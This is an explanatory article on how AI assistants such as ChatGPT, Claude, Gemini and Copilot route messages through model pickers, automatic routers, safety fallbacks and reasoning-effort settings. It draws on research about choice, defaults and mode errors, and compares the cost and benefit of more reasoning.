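# Model pickers, automatic routers and reasoning settings: which AI model answers, and whether it suits the task

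## How a message reaches a particular model

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, in which a person types a message and a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) writes the reply. One assistant usually contains several models, and most of these can put more or less work into a reply. Users can choose the model and the amount of work from a menu. If they don't, the company's default applies, and in some products software first reads the message and picks a model to suit it. Safety systems can then override the choice. OpenAI says a billion people use ChatGPT every week.

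### Why one product holds several models

Companies offer a choice of models mainly because of money and time. A larger model does more computation for every word it writes, so its answers tend to be better, but also slower and more expensive. This trade-off seems to remain, although Google announced in *Gemini 3 Flash comes to the Gemini app* (2025) that its new model had ended the choice between big models that were slow and expensive and fast ones that were less capable. Google still describes three tiers to its users: Flash-Lite for everyday jobs such as summarising, Flash for a balance of speed and reasoning, and Pro for complex mathematics and code, with a longer wait.

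Anthropic, Claude's developer, charges software developers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. A million input tokens cost $10 with Claude Fable 5.1 and $4 with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's specifications and pricing page, *Claude Fable 5*. App subscribers pay a flat fee, but the same costs count against a usage limit. Since May 2026 Google has measured Gemini use by the computing it takes, so, according to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, a complicated prompt, a long chat or the Pro model uses up the allowance sooner.

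Models may also suit different kinds of work. In *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*, Quickenden (2026) credits Claude Opus 5.5 with advanced reasoning and a grasp of long documents, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with speed and fluency. These descriptions are so loose that they are hard to act on. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives simpler advice. It recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most work and moving up to Fable 5.2 for demanding reasoning and long independent tasks, or when Opus at a higher setting still falls short.

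Safety can also determine which model a customer can use. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5 with the same specifications and at the same price as Claude Fable 5, but only to organisations it has verified, for defensive cybersecurity work. It restricts access because it worries about what some customers would do with the abilities the two models share.

### What a reasoning model does differently

A fast model starts answering at once, while a reasoning model first writes intermediate working, in which it can split the problem into parts or try an approach and abandon it. Producing this text takes time and computing power. The time varies widely. Microsoft says Think Deeper, a reasoning option in Copilot, takes up to ten seconds, whereas o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025, could take 10 to 15 minutes, according to TidBITS's *GPT-5 Reduces the Need to Choose Models in ChatGPT*.

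Most assistants now have a setting for how much of this working a model does, called reasoning effort here, which has blurred the line between fast models and reasoning models. For Plus and Pro subscribers, OpenAI uses one model for both quick replies and deeper reasoning. On the newest Claude models, app users can reduce the working by choosing a lower effort, but they can't switch it off. A menu entry is therefore best thought of as a mode, a named option that stands for a model, a reasoning effort or both. In December 2025, Gemini's menu had Fast, Thinking and Pro. Fast and Thinking were the same model and Pro was a different one, though the names didn't make this clear.

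Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide to its programming tool, suggests how a dissatisfied user can tell whether to change the model or raise the effort. If Claude had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, the job needs a more capable model. If Claude skipped a file or gave up on a change partway through, the job needs more effort, because effort in that tool also governs how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before it reports back. This is sensible, but it relies on the user being able to see what the model did and recognise a wrong answer. Programmers can often do this, but people asking about tax or medicine often can't.

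### The menus in late 2026

ChatGPT offers Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro, but Plus subscribers can go only as far as High, and people on the Free and Go plans get only Instant and an option called Think, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Claude lists its models by name (the newest are Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) and has effort levels from Low to Max, according to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*. Gemini offers Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, each at low, medium or high effort, and AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers also get an option called Deep Think. Since October, those subscribers can also use Gemini 4 Argon, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). For the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft lists Quick response, Think Deeper, Smart, Study and learn, and Search, on an undated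 help page that still names GPT-5 and may be out of date. The work version of Copilot offers models by name. Microsoft added Claude Fable 5.2 to it on 11 November, and GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on 20 November, according to the company's *Available today* (2026).

### From the send button to the answer

Suppose someone with a bad back asks a model whether they can take ibuprofen while on ramipril, which lowers blood pressure, and a water tablet. The question is harder than it looks, because a good answer has to notice that the three drugs together can injure the kidneys.

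The user chooses from the model picker, a menu of models and modes, but the company decides what each plan includes, and at work an administrator may have removed options or set the model that every new chat starts with. Anyone who doesn't choose gets the default. On ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, the default is GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and selecting Think makes Luna reason more but doesn't switch to a stronger model. For Gemini users without a subscription, the default is Flash-Lite. Li (2026) reports in *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* that these users can no longer switch models by hand and that their picker offers them "Auto". Google's own table lists only Flash-Lite for them, so Auto seems to use only that model.

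The model behind a selection can also change without the user doing anything. ChatGPT's menu has an entry called Latest. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2, people who had selected Latest moved to the new model, while people who had selected GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on it. Still, selection is the step that users can see best. Claude, for example, shows the model's name and the effort level next to the send button.

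Some products then pass the message to a router, software that chooses which model will answer or how much reasoning it will use. The company builds the router and sets its aims, while users can mostly just leave it on or avoid it. Copilot's Smart mode works this way, replying quickly or after longer reasoning depending on the task. Quartz (2026) reported that in Microsoft's office programs, Copilot may select a model based on the task, or users may choose one where a selector is available. In ChatGPT around the middle of 2026, when GPT-5.5 was in use, a message sent in Instant could be switched to Thinking if the software classified it as complex. By October OpenAI had ended this for Plus and Pro subscribers, and typing "think harder" no longer changed the reasoning level. Business customers still have a setting that lets Instant add reasoning automatically.

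Users sometimes can't see a router's decision. OpenAI explained that ChatGPT always displayed a trace of the reasoning when a user chose Thinking by hand, but might leave it out when Instant passed a message to Thinking and the reasoning was brief. This is a small example of a silent switch, a change of model, effort or quality that the product doesn't show. The switch to Thinking was in the user's favour, but a switch could easily work against someone asking the ibuprofen question if a router took that one short sentence in everyday words for a simple question.

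Safety classifiers also examine the message. A classifier is a small automated system that sorts messages into categories, such as dangerous or harmless, and the company decides which categories count and how strict to be. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, which covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, that its checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. If a check flags the request, Claude normally runs it again on an Opus model. This is called a fallback, which means that another model, usually a less capable one, answers because the chosen one was blocked or unavailable. Checks can also stop a reply midway, and Anthropic has separate billing rules for those requests and for requests that it blocks before Claude replies.

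Companies can also use safety routing, which sends a message to a model they judge to be more careful, either because of the message's topic or because the user seems to be in distress. In the October 2026 version of *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety", even though it no longer moved their hard questions up from Instant. OpenAI had removed that sentence from the page by December, but the removal doesn't show that the switching had stopped.

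The models run on computers in data centres, which have limited capacity, so companies ration it by rules they set in advance. When a ChatGPT subscriber reaches a limit on Thinking, the conversation may continue on another model. On the $200 Pro plan, a user who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro is automatically moved to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, an older model at a modest effort setting. Gemini subscribers who use up their allowance can continue with Flash-Lite. Microsoft gives paying customers priority for Think Deeper when capacity is short. ChatGPT shows users when an allowance resets, if it has that information, but users can't see how busy the computers are.

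The answer may arrive with a label showing which model replied. This can differ from the name in the picker, which shows the option selected for the next message. After a fallback, Claude displays a notice and labels the response with the model that wrote it, and the picker stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back. The company decides how much detail to give, and one name can cover more than one model. In ChatGPT's menu, "GPT-6" means GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High, but GPT-6 Astra at Pro.

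### Capability and caution

The chosen model can be a poor fit in capability or in caution. Capability is whether it can do the task well with the effort it spends. Caution is how readily it warns, asks a question first, points to help or refuses. These are separate scales, and the most capable model is not necessarily the safest. A company may send a risky request to a weaker model precisely because the stronger one could do more harm with it. A model can have too little or too much of either, so there are four possible errors.

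The fastest model, at its default setting, may be too weak for the ibuprofen question. It might identify the risk of combining ibuprofen with ramipril but miss the added risk from the water tablet. It might also get everything right, since fast models have improved a great deal, but the user can't easily tell whether it has. The writer Ethan Mollick, whom TidBITS quoted in August 2025, complained that many people had never seen what AI could do because ChatGPT's default kept them on a fast, weak model.

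The opposite mistake is sending an easy question to a slow model. A writer for TechRadar gave the average speed of a jumbo jet as an example of a question for Instant, and the outlook for memory-chip prices as one for Thinking. Sending the jumbo jet question to a slow model wastes a few seconds and uses up some of the user's allowance. Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model* warns against using a large model's share of the limit on work that a small one could handle. A user who does this all morning may have only the weaker model left for a hard question in the afternoon.

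A very capable model can still take too little care. Suppose someone asks for help writing farewell letters to each member of their family and mentions not having slept for days. A model that treats this as a writing task will produce good letters, when it should have stopped to ask how the person was.

A nursing student might ask how a toxin blocks the signal between nerve and muscle. If a classifier flags the question as dangerous, that is a false positive, a harmless message caught by a check meant for harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the blocks on Fable 5 and 5.1 are intentionally broad and catch a large share of the biology questions it considers open to misuse, including those about toxicology. The student probably loses little, because Opus can explain nerve toxins well. A professional biologist loses much more, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the two models for such work.

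The wording of a message doesn't always show how much caution the answer needs. "How many ibuprofen tablets are too many?" might come from a parent who has found a toddler with an open packet, or from someone thinking of suicide. Both need a correct answer fast, but the second person also needs other help.

Users also notice a delay, or a message that their request has gone to another model, far more easily than they notice a poor answer. A poor answer about three medicines can read as smoothly as a good one, and the person with the letters may never realise that a more careful model would have asked a question. User complaints are therefore likely to over-represent delays and restrictions.

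## How people choose from a model picker

To choose well, the person asking about ibuprofen, ramipril and a water tablet needs to know what the names in the menu mean, how hard the question is, how much harm a wrong answer could do, and how much money, waiting time or usage allowance a better answer would require. This information is harder to find than it looks, and little of it is in the menu.

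### What the user would have to know

In the spring of 2026, someone on ChatGPT's Free plan who selected Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini. A subscriber who selected Thinking got the full GPT-5.4 Thinking, and got the mini version only after using up an allowance. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* explain this, but the picker didn't list GPT-5.4 mini.

A setting can also change while its name stays the same. On 10 January OpenAI shortened the thinking time of the Standard and Light settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking, because it had seen that users preferred quicker replies. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake, and didn't restore it until 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who picked Extended for important questions got less thinking than they were used to. OpenAI also says that thinking times on different models aren't directly comparable, so what a user learns about a setting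 on one model may not carry over to another.

Judging a question's difficulty is a different kind of problem, because it takes some of the knowledge that the user is asking for. Someone who already knows that the three drugs interact has less need for a strong model. One participant in a diary study by Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), *One Is Not Enough*, used Gemini's Fast mode for casual questions such as "pharmacy recommendations", because they thought these don't need reasoning. That is right if the participant wanted to find a chemist's shop that is open late, but not if they wanted help choosing a painkiller, which raises the same problem as the ibuprofen question.

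Users can judge better than the company how serious an error would be, because they know whether the answer is for a pub quiz or for a sick parent, and the company often doesn't. But they don't know how much more often the cheaper mode goes wrong, and the difference can be large. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model had to decide whether to accept, reject or carry on, and it chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with thinking on and in 74 with it off. Even at the high setting, thinking added less than a twentieth of a US cent to the cost of a decision.

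That is the price for developers. For people using an app, the choice affects how long they wait and how much of their allowance they use, but they usually can't see how much a question will use before they send it. *From Perception to Action* (2026) points out that ChatGPT and Claude both present the choice as one between performance, speed and price, and don't show how much electricity each option uses.

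Users can read about the models before choosing, but this takes time. *Which ChatGPT model should you use in 2026?* (Vargas, 2024), a guide for general readers that Digital Trends last updated in August 2026, takes an estimated 11 minutes to read. The choice isn't easy for specialists either. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to collect a sample of prompts, have people annotate them, and see which model does best. It also presents a way to choose the prompts most worth annotating, so that fewer annotations are enough. Neither method is practical for someone with a single question about back pain.

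### Acting as if the system were in another mode

The psychologist Donald Norman described an earlier version of this problem, the mode error, in *Design Rules Based on Analyses of Human Error* (1983). A person makes a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Norman's examples included text editors in which the same key typed a letter in one mode and carried out a command in another, so someone who thought they were typing could delete a line. He advised designers to avoid modes if they could, and otherwise to mark them distinctly and give each its own commands, so that a command given in the wrong mode would do no damage.

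Aircraft made the problem more serious. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods put 20 airline pilots through a simulated flight with tasks that tested their understanding of the flight computer. The pilots coped with routine work. Their difficulties came mostly from losing track of which mode was active and from not fully understanding what the modes did, mainly in unusual situations with little time. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Sarter and Woods argued that automation had changed the typical mistake from pressing the wrong key to failing to notice a mode change and step in. A text editor changes mode when the user tells it to, but a flight computer can also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a set altitude.

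The crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, which killed 87 people, is a well-known example. The same knob set the autopilot's descent as an angle or a speed, depending on the mode. The investigators couldn't be certain what had happened, but one likely explanation is that the crew wanted a gentle descent of 3.3 degrees and entered it while the autopilot was in speed mode, so the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

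Both kinds of error can occur in a chat assistant. Norman's occurs when, for example, someone sets ChatGPT to Instant for a few quick questions, forgets, and pastes in a tenancy agreement an hour later. The kind that Sarter and Woods described occurs when the product makes the change. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as a fallback for people who had reached their limit on the normal model, and said it wouldn't appear in the picker because it was a fallback.

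The comparison is limited because pilots train for months on one aircraft, and the wrong mode in a chat assistant usually wastes only a few seconds or produces a mediocre paragraph. But the chat user's mistake is harder to notice. The person at the text editor sees the line disappear, and a pilot has instruments that show the rate of descent. A poor answer doesn't show that the mode is wrong, so the mistake can go on indefinitely.

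### Long menus and defaults

A common explanation for poor choices is that there are too many options. The best-known evidence is *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), for which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop. With 24 jams on display, 60% of passing shoppers stopped, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jar. With six jams, 40% stopped, and 30% of those bought one.

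Later studies often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with about 5,000 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, though individual experiments found strong effects in both directions. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) tried to explain this variation and found that large assortments cause trouble mainly when the options are hard to compare, the decision itself is difficult, or people don't know what they prefer. It also mattered whether people were trying to choose or just looking around.

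Most levels of a model picker have only five or six entries, so their number is probably not the main problem. But the entries are hard to compare and many users have no settled preference, and even a short menu can be too much under those conditions. If that is right, explaining how the entries differ will help more than removing one or two.

People who find a menu hard can ignore it and get the default. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, 82% when they were donors unless they opted out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. In *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 experiments on defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research, although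 the results varied widely. Defaults had more effect when people took them as a recommendation.

That finding matters for AI products because users may well assume that the company has chosen the default that works best. The company also has to consider other things, above all what each answer costs to produce. People do seem to stay with the default. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fewer than 1% of free users were using a reasoning model on any given day before ChatGPT began choosing for them in August 2025. But some of the others may not have needed a reasoning model, or may have had little access to one on their plan, while others may never have considered switching, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

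### Studies of people choosing between models

A search of human-computer interaction papers from 2025 and 2026 found few direct tests of how people choose a model, and none that measured how often they picked the better one for a task. The closest is *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), an experiment with 365 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant chose between two models with the same invented name, one with five stars for performance and the other with three, and then used the one they chose. Unknown to the participants, both were GPT-4o mini.

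Of the 192 people who saw only the star ratings, 4.7% chose the three-star model. The other 173 also saw an energy label like the ones on European fridges, with the five-star model graded F and the three-star model graded B. In that group, 39.3% chose the three-star model. Klesel and Messer note that such nudges usually have modest effects, and they expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory. The participants had no important task to do, so giving up two stars made no noticeable difference to them.

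How people rated the models afterwards may matter more for model pickers. Among people who saw the energy label, those who chose the three-star model were less satisfied with it than those who chose the five-star model were with theirs (median scores of 5.33 and 6.00), and they rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people experienced what the stars had led them to expect. That is plausible, but participants chose their own model, and people who care about energy use may be harder to please with AI. An experiment that assigned the stars at random would settle it. Until someone runs one, a subscriber's feeling that Pro gives better answers than Instant is weak evidence that it does, because the subscriber knew which model was answering.

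Blind comparisons avoid this problem. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie or for neither. The site reveals the names only after the vote. The votes show which answers people prefer, and many thousands of them produce a stable ranking. They can't show whether people could recognise a model, because visitors aren't asked to guess which one wrote each answer.

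Arena's ranking is less useful to one person than it looks. Its ratings work like chess ratings. If model A has rating *R*ₐ and model B has rating *R*ᵦ, the chance that a voter prefers A's answer, ignoring ties, is 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)). A lead of 50 points gives A a 57% chance of winning any one vote. With that lead, someone who ran nine blind comparisons and chose the model that won the most would choose A only about two times in three. Accuracy scores also overlap between models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compared the 20 models with the most responses in a set of Arena data. Their mean scores ranged from 6.5 to 8.8, but most of the variation was between answers from the same model. A single good or bad answer is therefore weak evidence of how good a model is.

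People still seem to form their opinions from small samples and then keep them. One diary keeper in the study by Pyo and colleagues found ChatGPT showy and Claude calm on early use, and had trusted Claude for writing ever since. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey of 388 people, mostly from online technology communities. ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had switched from a competitor. This could be loyalty to a first choice, or people who try several assistants may be more critical of all of them.

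An experiment gives firmer evidence that people change their opinions slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared how much people changed their estimates of an AI's accuracy with how much they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. People changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have. When the evidence justified raising an estimate by 20 points, they raised it by about 10. People who thought the AI was more accurate handed it more decisions. Knowing more about AI made no reliable difference to how many decisions people handed over.

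The diary study gives the fullest picture of how people choose day to day. Pyo and colleagues asked ten people in their twenties, most of them working in or studying engineering or design, to record each use of an AI model for four days, then interviewed them about the 129 entries. All ten had a main model and at least one other for checking, polishing or special jobs. Some followed what experts were saying on LinkedIn, and one trusted only benchmark scores. Another, who was spending more than $10 a day, sent trivial questions to Gemini's Fast mode to save money.

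Three of the ten participants matched the model to the difficulty of the job. One used Gemini's Thinking mode for anything that needed a logical flow and switched to Fast to change a single word in the result. This is how the companies hope people will use a picker, and it works well here because the user can see the first answer and knows how small the second task is. Three participants sometimes blamed themselves when an answer was poor, and rewrote the prompt on the same model. One compared a user who complains after lazy prompting to a bad driver who blames the car. Blaming the prompt will often be fair, but it could also keep someone on a model too weak for the job.

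Pyo and colleagues recruited only people who already used at least two services, so their participants had far more practice than most users. The study recorded why people chose a model but didn't check whether the choice was right. In interviews for *LLMartini* (2025), people who compared several models said they were more inclined to trust an answer containing something unexpected, because it suggested the model had considered the question more fully. This is a doubtful sign, since invented facts can also be unexpected.

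*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) examines how well people do when models disagree. Teams answered questions with help from two AI systems, and the figures cover cases where the team had a real choice between answers and at least one answer was right. Excluding cases where both systems agreed and the team accepted their answer, teams relied on their own knowledge 75.2% of the time and were right in 90.9% of those cases. They were right 83.3% of the time when they relied on the systems' explanations, 54.5% when they went by how confident a system appeared, and 50% when they seemed to choose at random. They relied on a model's reputation in only 4.2% of cases.

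These teams were choosing between finished answers, which is easier than choosing a model before seeing what it will write. They also probably used their own knowledge where they could, so the 90.9% partly reflects easier questions. Even so, the gap is consistent with the trouble people have judging difficulty. People choose well among AI answers in subjects they know, but the person with three medicines is asking ChatGPT because they don't know the subject.

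### How ChatGPT's menu changed in 2026

OpenAI redesigned its picker repeatedly during the year. On 17 March it reduced the main menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro. It moved the switch that let ChatGPT choose between Instant and Thinking behind a Configure button, where users could also set how long Thinking and Pro would think. On 28 April it moved the picker into the message box on the web and put the effort settings in the picker itself. On 10 June it made the biggest change, replacing the names with levels. On 6 August it added a slider, which Android Authority reported was behind a speedometer icon in the app's toolbar.

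| Before 10 June | From 10 June | On the slider, from 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | Instant | Instant |
| Thinking, Light | removed | none |
| Thinking, Standard | Medium | Medium |
| Thinking, Extended | High | High |
| Thinking, Heavy | Extra High | Extra High |
| Pro Standard | Pro Standard | Pro |
| Pro Extended | Pro Extended | Pro |

One clear advantage of the new names is that anyone can see that High is more than Medium, whereas few people could have guessed whether Extended was more than Heavy. But the names no longer include the word Thinking, which was a clue that moving from Instant to Medium turns on extended reasoning, while moving from Medium to High only adds to it. OpenAI wants the steps to feel alike, and said in its August announcement that moving up from Instant should feel like the same model taking more time, not a switch to a different model with its own tone.

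Pro, at the top of the slider, is the exception because it runs a different model. GPT-6 can also build diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements into an answer at every position from Instant to Extra High, but not at Pro. A user who drags the slider all the way up, believing that more is always better, loses these elements unintentionally.

Free users got a button marked Think instead of a slider. OpenAI's picture of it shows a box headed "Get smarter answers", which offers a choice between turning on deeper reasoning and upgrading to Plus. Showing these options together is a good way to sell Plus, but some people may come to think that better answers always cost money.

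Some controls were still hard to find after the June redesign. Subscribers who wanted to stop Instant from switching itself to Medium had to look in the general settings. That same month, *3 hidden ChatGPT settings most people never turn on* (Caswell, 2026) included the thinking-level control, and *I found a hidden ChatGPT setting* (Barlow, 2026) described one in the iPhone app that changes how hard the model thinks. Caswell's "most people" isn't a measurement, but both journalists were presenting effort settings as discoveries days after OpenAI had announced a simpler menu for them, which suggests that the settings were still easy to miss. On paid plans, the phone apps also let users hold down the send button to pick a model for a single message. This is a good way to prevent mode errors because the choice applies only to that message, but the button gives no sign that it has this function.

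ChatGPT also has separate pickers for ordinary chat, for Work, which carries out longer tasks, and for Codex, which writes software. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT* explained that ChatGPT now had GPT-6 but that readers couldn't use it in Chat. The option names also differ between pickers. OpenAI removed Light from the chat menu in June, but Work still had an effort level called Light in October.

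Users can most easily be mistaken about the model when they use voice. Since July, a separate model, GPT-Live-1, has done the listening and speaking for most paying users, and a smaller version has done so for free users. At first, Plus and Pro subscribers who reached a daily limit were moved to the smaller version. OpenAI ended that on 9 September, and on the same day it let the voice model call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions. Users have the same model and effort controls for this as in text chat. Someone who selects High and starts talking is therefore using two models, and the setting applies to the one that handles the harder questions. If the voice model treats the ibuprofen question as easy, it may never pass it on. Live video and screen sharing still used an older voice system in November.

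Quick answers, which OpenAI introduced in April, are an exception for text. They reply faster to common factual questions when ChatGPT already has a high-confidence answer, but they don't draw on the user's memories or past chats. That is harmless for a question about the seven wonders of the world. Users can turn the feature off under Personalization, but not in the picker.

### Whether users should have to choose at all

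Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, has argued for hiding the menu: "The user shouldn't have to learn so much to use a product." Srinivas wanted software to decide whether a question needed a quick answer, a search, slow reasoning or a long research report, and to leave a simple selector for people with technical knowledge. The research on choosing supports much of this, as does Norman's first piece of advice, to do without modes. People can't easily judge how hard a question is in a subject they don't know, they revise their opinions of a model slowly, and many will stay with the default whatever the menu offers.

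However, Srinivas was replying to an accusation. Al-Sibai reports in *Perplexity AI CEO Denies Rumors Company Is Disintegrating Behind the Scenes* that a Reddit user had complained that Perplexity kept going back to Auto whatever people selected, and suspected that the company was saving money. Srinivas denied it. Some ChatGPT users had the same suspicion in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*. Nobody outside either company could easily check. A company that pays for every answer has a reason to choose the cheaper model, and users who can choose for themselves don't have to trust the company to act in good faith.

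A model picker doesn't guarantee users control over which model answers. When OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, users asked what the picker was for if the company could override their choice, and wanted paying customers to be able to turn overrides off. The Decoder cautioned that these users were unusually engaged and that most people never explore the model types. It gave no figures, but the claim fits what is known about defaults.

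Klesel and Messer cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people were happier with a social media feed when they had a setting to control it, whether or not the setting did anything. People may like model pickers for the same reason, so their satisfaction with one, or their anger at losing it, doesn't show that they chose well with it.

The stronger argument for keeping some control is that users know things the software doesn't. Someone who asks a short question about painkillers may know that it concerns a parent with weak kidneys and that an extra minute of waiting doesn't matter, but the router has only the question to go on. In a five-day field study, *From Perception to Action* found that its 11 participants often used an energy-saving mode for tasks that weren't critical, which suggests that people can sort their questions by importance when an option has a plain purpose.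 The sample is too small to settle this, and the study didn't show that the sorting was accurate. Still, it points to a menu that would let users say how much an answer matters and leave the software to work out how hard the question is. ChatGPT's slider comes close to this, but its labels describe the model's effort, so users have to work out how much effort an important question needs.

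## What a reasoning setting changes in the answer

A user who moves ChatGPT from Medium to High, or Claude from Low to Max, keeps the same model but has it do more work. The extra work can improve answers very substantially in competition mathematics. It improves them less in medicine, and it helps little when the model lacks a fact it needs.

### How the setting works

A token budget is the simplest way to control reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues enforced one in *s1* (2025) with a program outside the model. When the reasoning reached the limit, the program inserted the marker that ends it, which forced the model to answer. When the model stopped too soon, the program added the word "Wait", and the model kept reasoning. Anthropic also used to have developers set a token budget, and Claude Opus 4.5 still accepts one.

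On newer models the setting is usually a label that the model has learned to respond to. OpenAI described how this works in gpt-oss, a pair of models it released for anyone to download in August 2025. A line such as "Reasoning: high" goes into the instructions that the model reads before the user's message, and OpenAI trained the models to reason at greater length at higher levels. Claude seems to work similarly. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that the system writes the effort value into the prompt, and its *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Developers can also use a separate control to set a strict limit on the reasoning and the answer together. OpenAI warns that a model can use up the whole limit on reasoning, leaving the developer to pay for a response with no answer.

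At most levels, the model also adjusts how much it reasons to suit each message. At medium effort, Claude may skip the reasoning if a question looks simple, and OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks. Selecting High for the question about ibuprofen, ramipril and a water tablet therefore makes careful reasoning more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the model, like a router, can still treat a hard question as simple.

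*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) includes a test of Claude Opus 5 at every effort level on questions that forced it to pick one of two options. The model did no visible thinking at the two lowest levels, and at the highest it did some on only about a fifth of prompts. Its choices showed no clear change across levels. Anthropic had described the highest level as one at which Claude always thinks, but its examples used the older Claude Opus 4.8, so the description may not have applied to Opus 5.

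At lower effort, Claude makes fewer tool calls (steps such as running a search or opening a file) and tends to act without first explaining its plan. In long tasks at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. The reply may still be about as long, since Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of replies on Claude Fable 5.2. A user therefore can't judge from an answer's length how much work went into it.

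The same label can mean different things on different models. Claude Sonnet 5 at medium performs about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high, and Anthropic set the levels differently again on Sonnet 5.5. The differences between companies can be larger. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that at max effort GPT-6 Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task on the firm's main set of tests, while Claude Fable 5.1 used 78,000 and got the same score.

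### What low and high effort cost

Developers pay for the working at the same rate as for the answer, even when they can't see it. The cost of one question is

(input tokens × input price + (working tokens + answer tokens) × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

with both prices in dollars per million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 for input and $40 for output, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. OpenAI says its models may write anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of working. Suppose that the ibuprofen question and its instructions take 100 tokens and the answer takes 400, and that the model writes 300 tokens of working at low effort and 6,000 at high. These token counts are made up for the example, but they are within OpenAI's range.

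| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.7 cents | 6.4 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9 cents | 25.7 cents |

In this example, raising the effort makes the question about nine times as expensive, while moving from Sol to Astra makes it four times as expensive. The cheaper model at high effort costs more than twice as much as the expensive one at low effort. A company can therefore save money by lowering the effort and leaving the model's name unchanged, which users are less likely to notice than a change of model.

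Measured cost differences are often smaller than this. GPT-6 Astra cost Artificial Analysis an average of $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at max, about four times as much. Those were mostly long professional tasks that also required the model to read files and use tools, so reasoning probably made up a smaller share of the cost.

The wait before the answer begins also grows with each higher setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* lists it as 2.8 seconds at low, 5.6 at medium, 9.3 at high, 14.1 at extra high and 22.9 at max. An extra 20 seconds hardly matters for a single question about medicines, but it would add almost 17 minutes in a programming tool that calls the model 50 times in a row.

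### Large gains in mathematics, smaller ones in health

OpenAI published results for gpt-oss at each effort level, which makes it possible to see what effort does while the model stays the same. These are the scores of the larger version, in per cent:

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics, no tools) | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, no tools) | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
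| HealthBench | 53.0 | 55.9 | 57.6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.8 | 26.9 | 30.0 |

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with marking criteria written by doctors. An answer can earn points for asking about other medicines or saying when to go to hospital, and lose them for bad advice. High effort added 42 points in mathematics but fewer than five on the full health test. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, the smaller gpt-oss model's score rose from 9.0 to 12.9 at medium effort, then fell to 10.8 at high.

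A likely reason is that a model can check its steps in a mathematics problem, so more working gives it more chances to find a mistake. A good health answer depends more on having the relevant facts and including them. The ibuprofen question requires both facts and reasoning, because the model has to recall what each drug does to the kidneys and then combine the three effects. Extra working could help it combine them, but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

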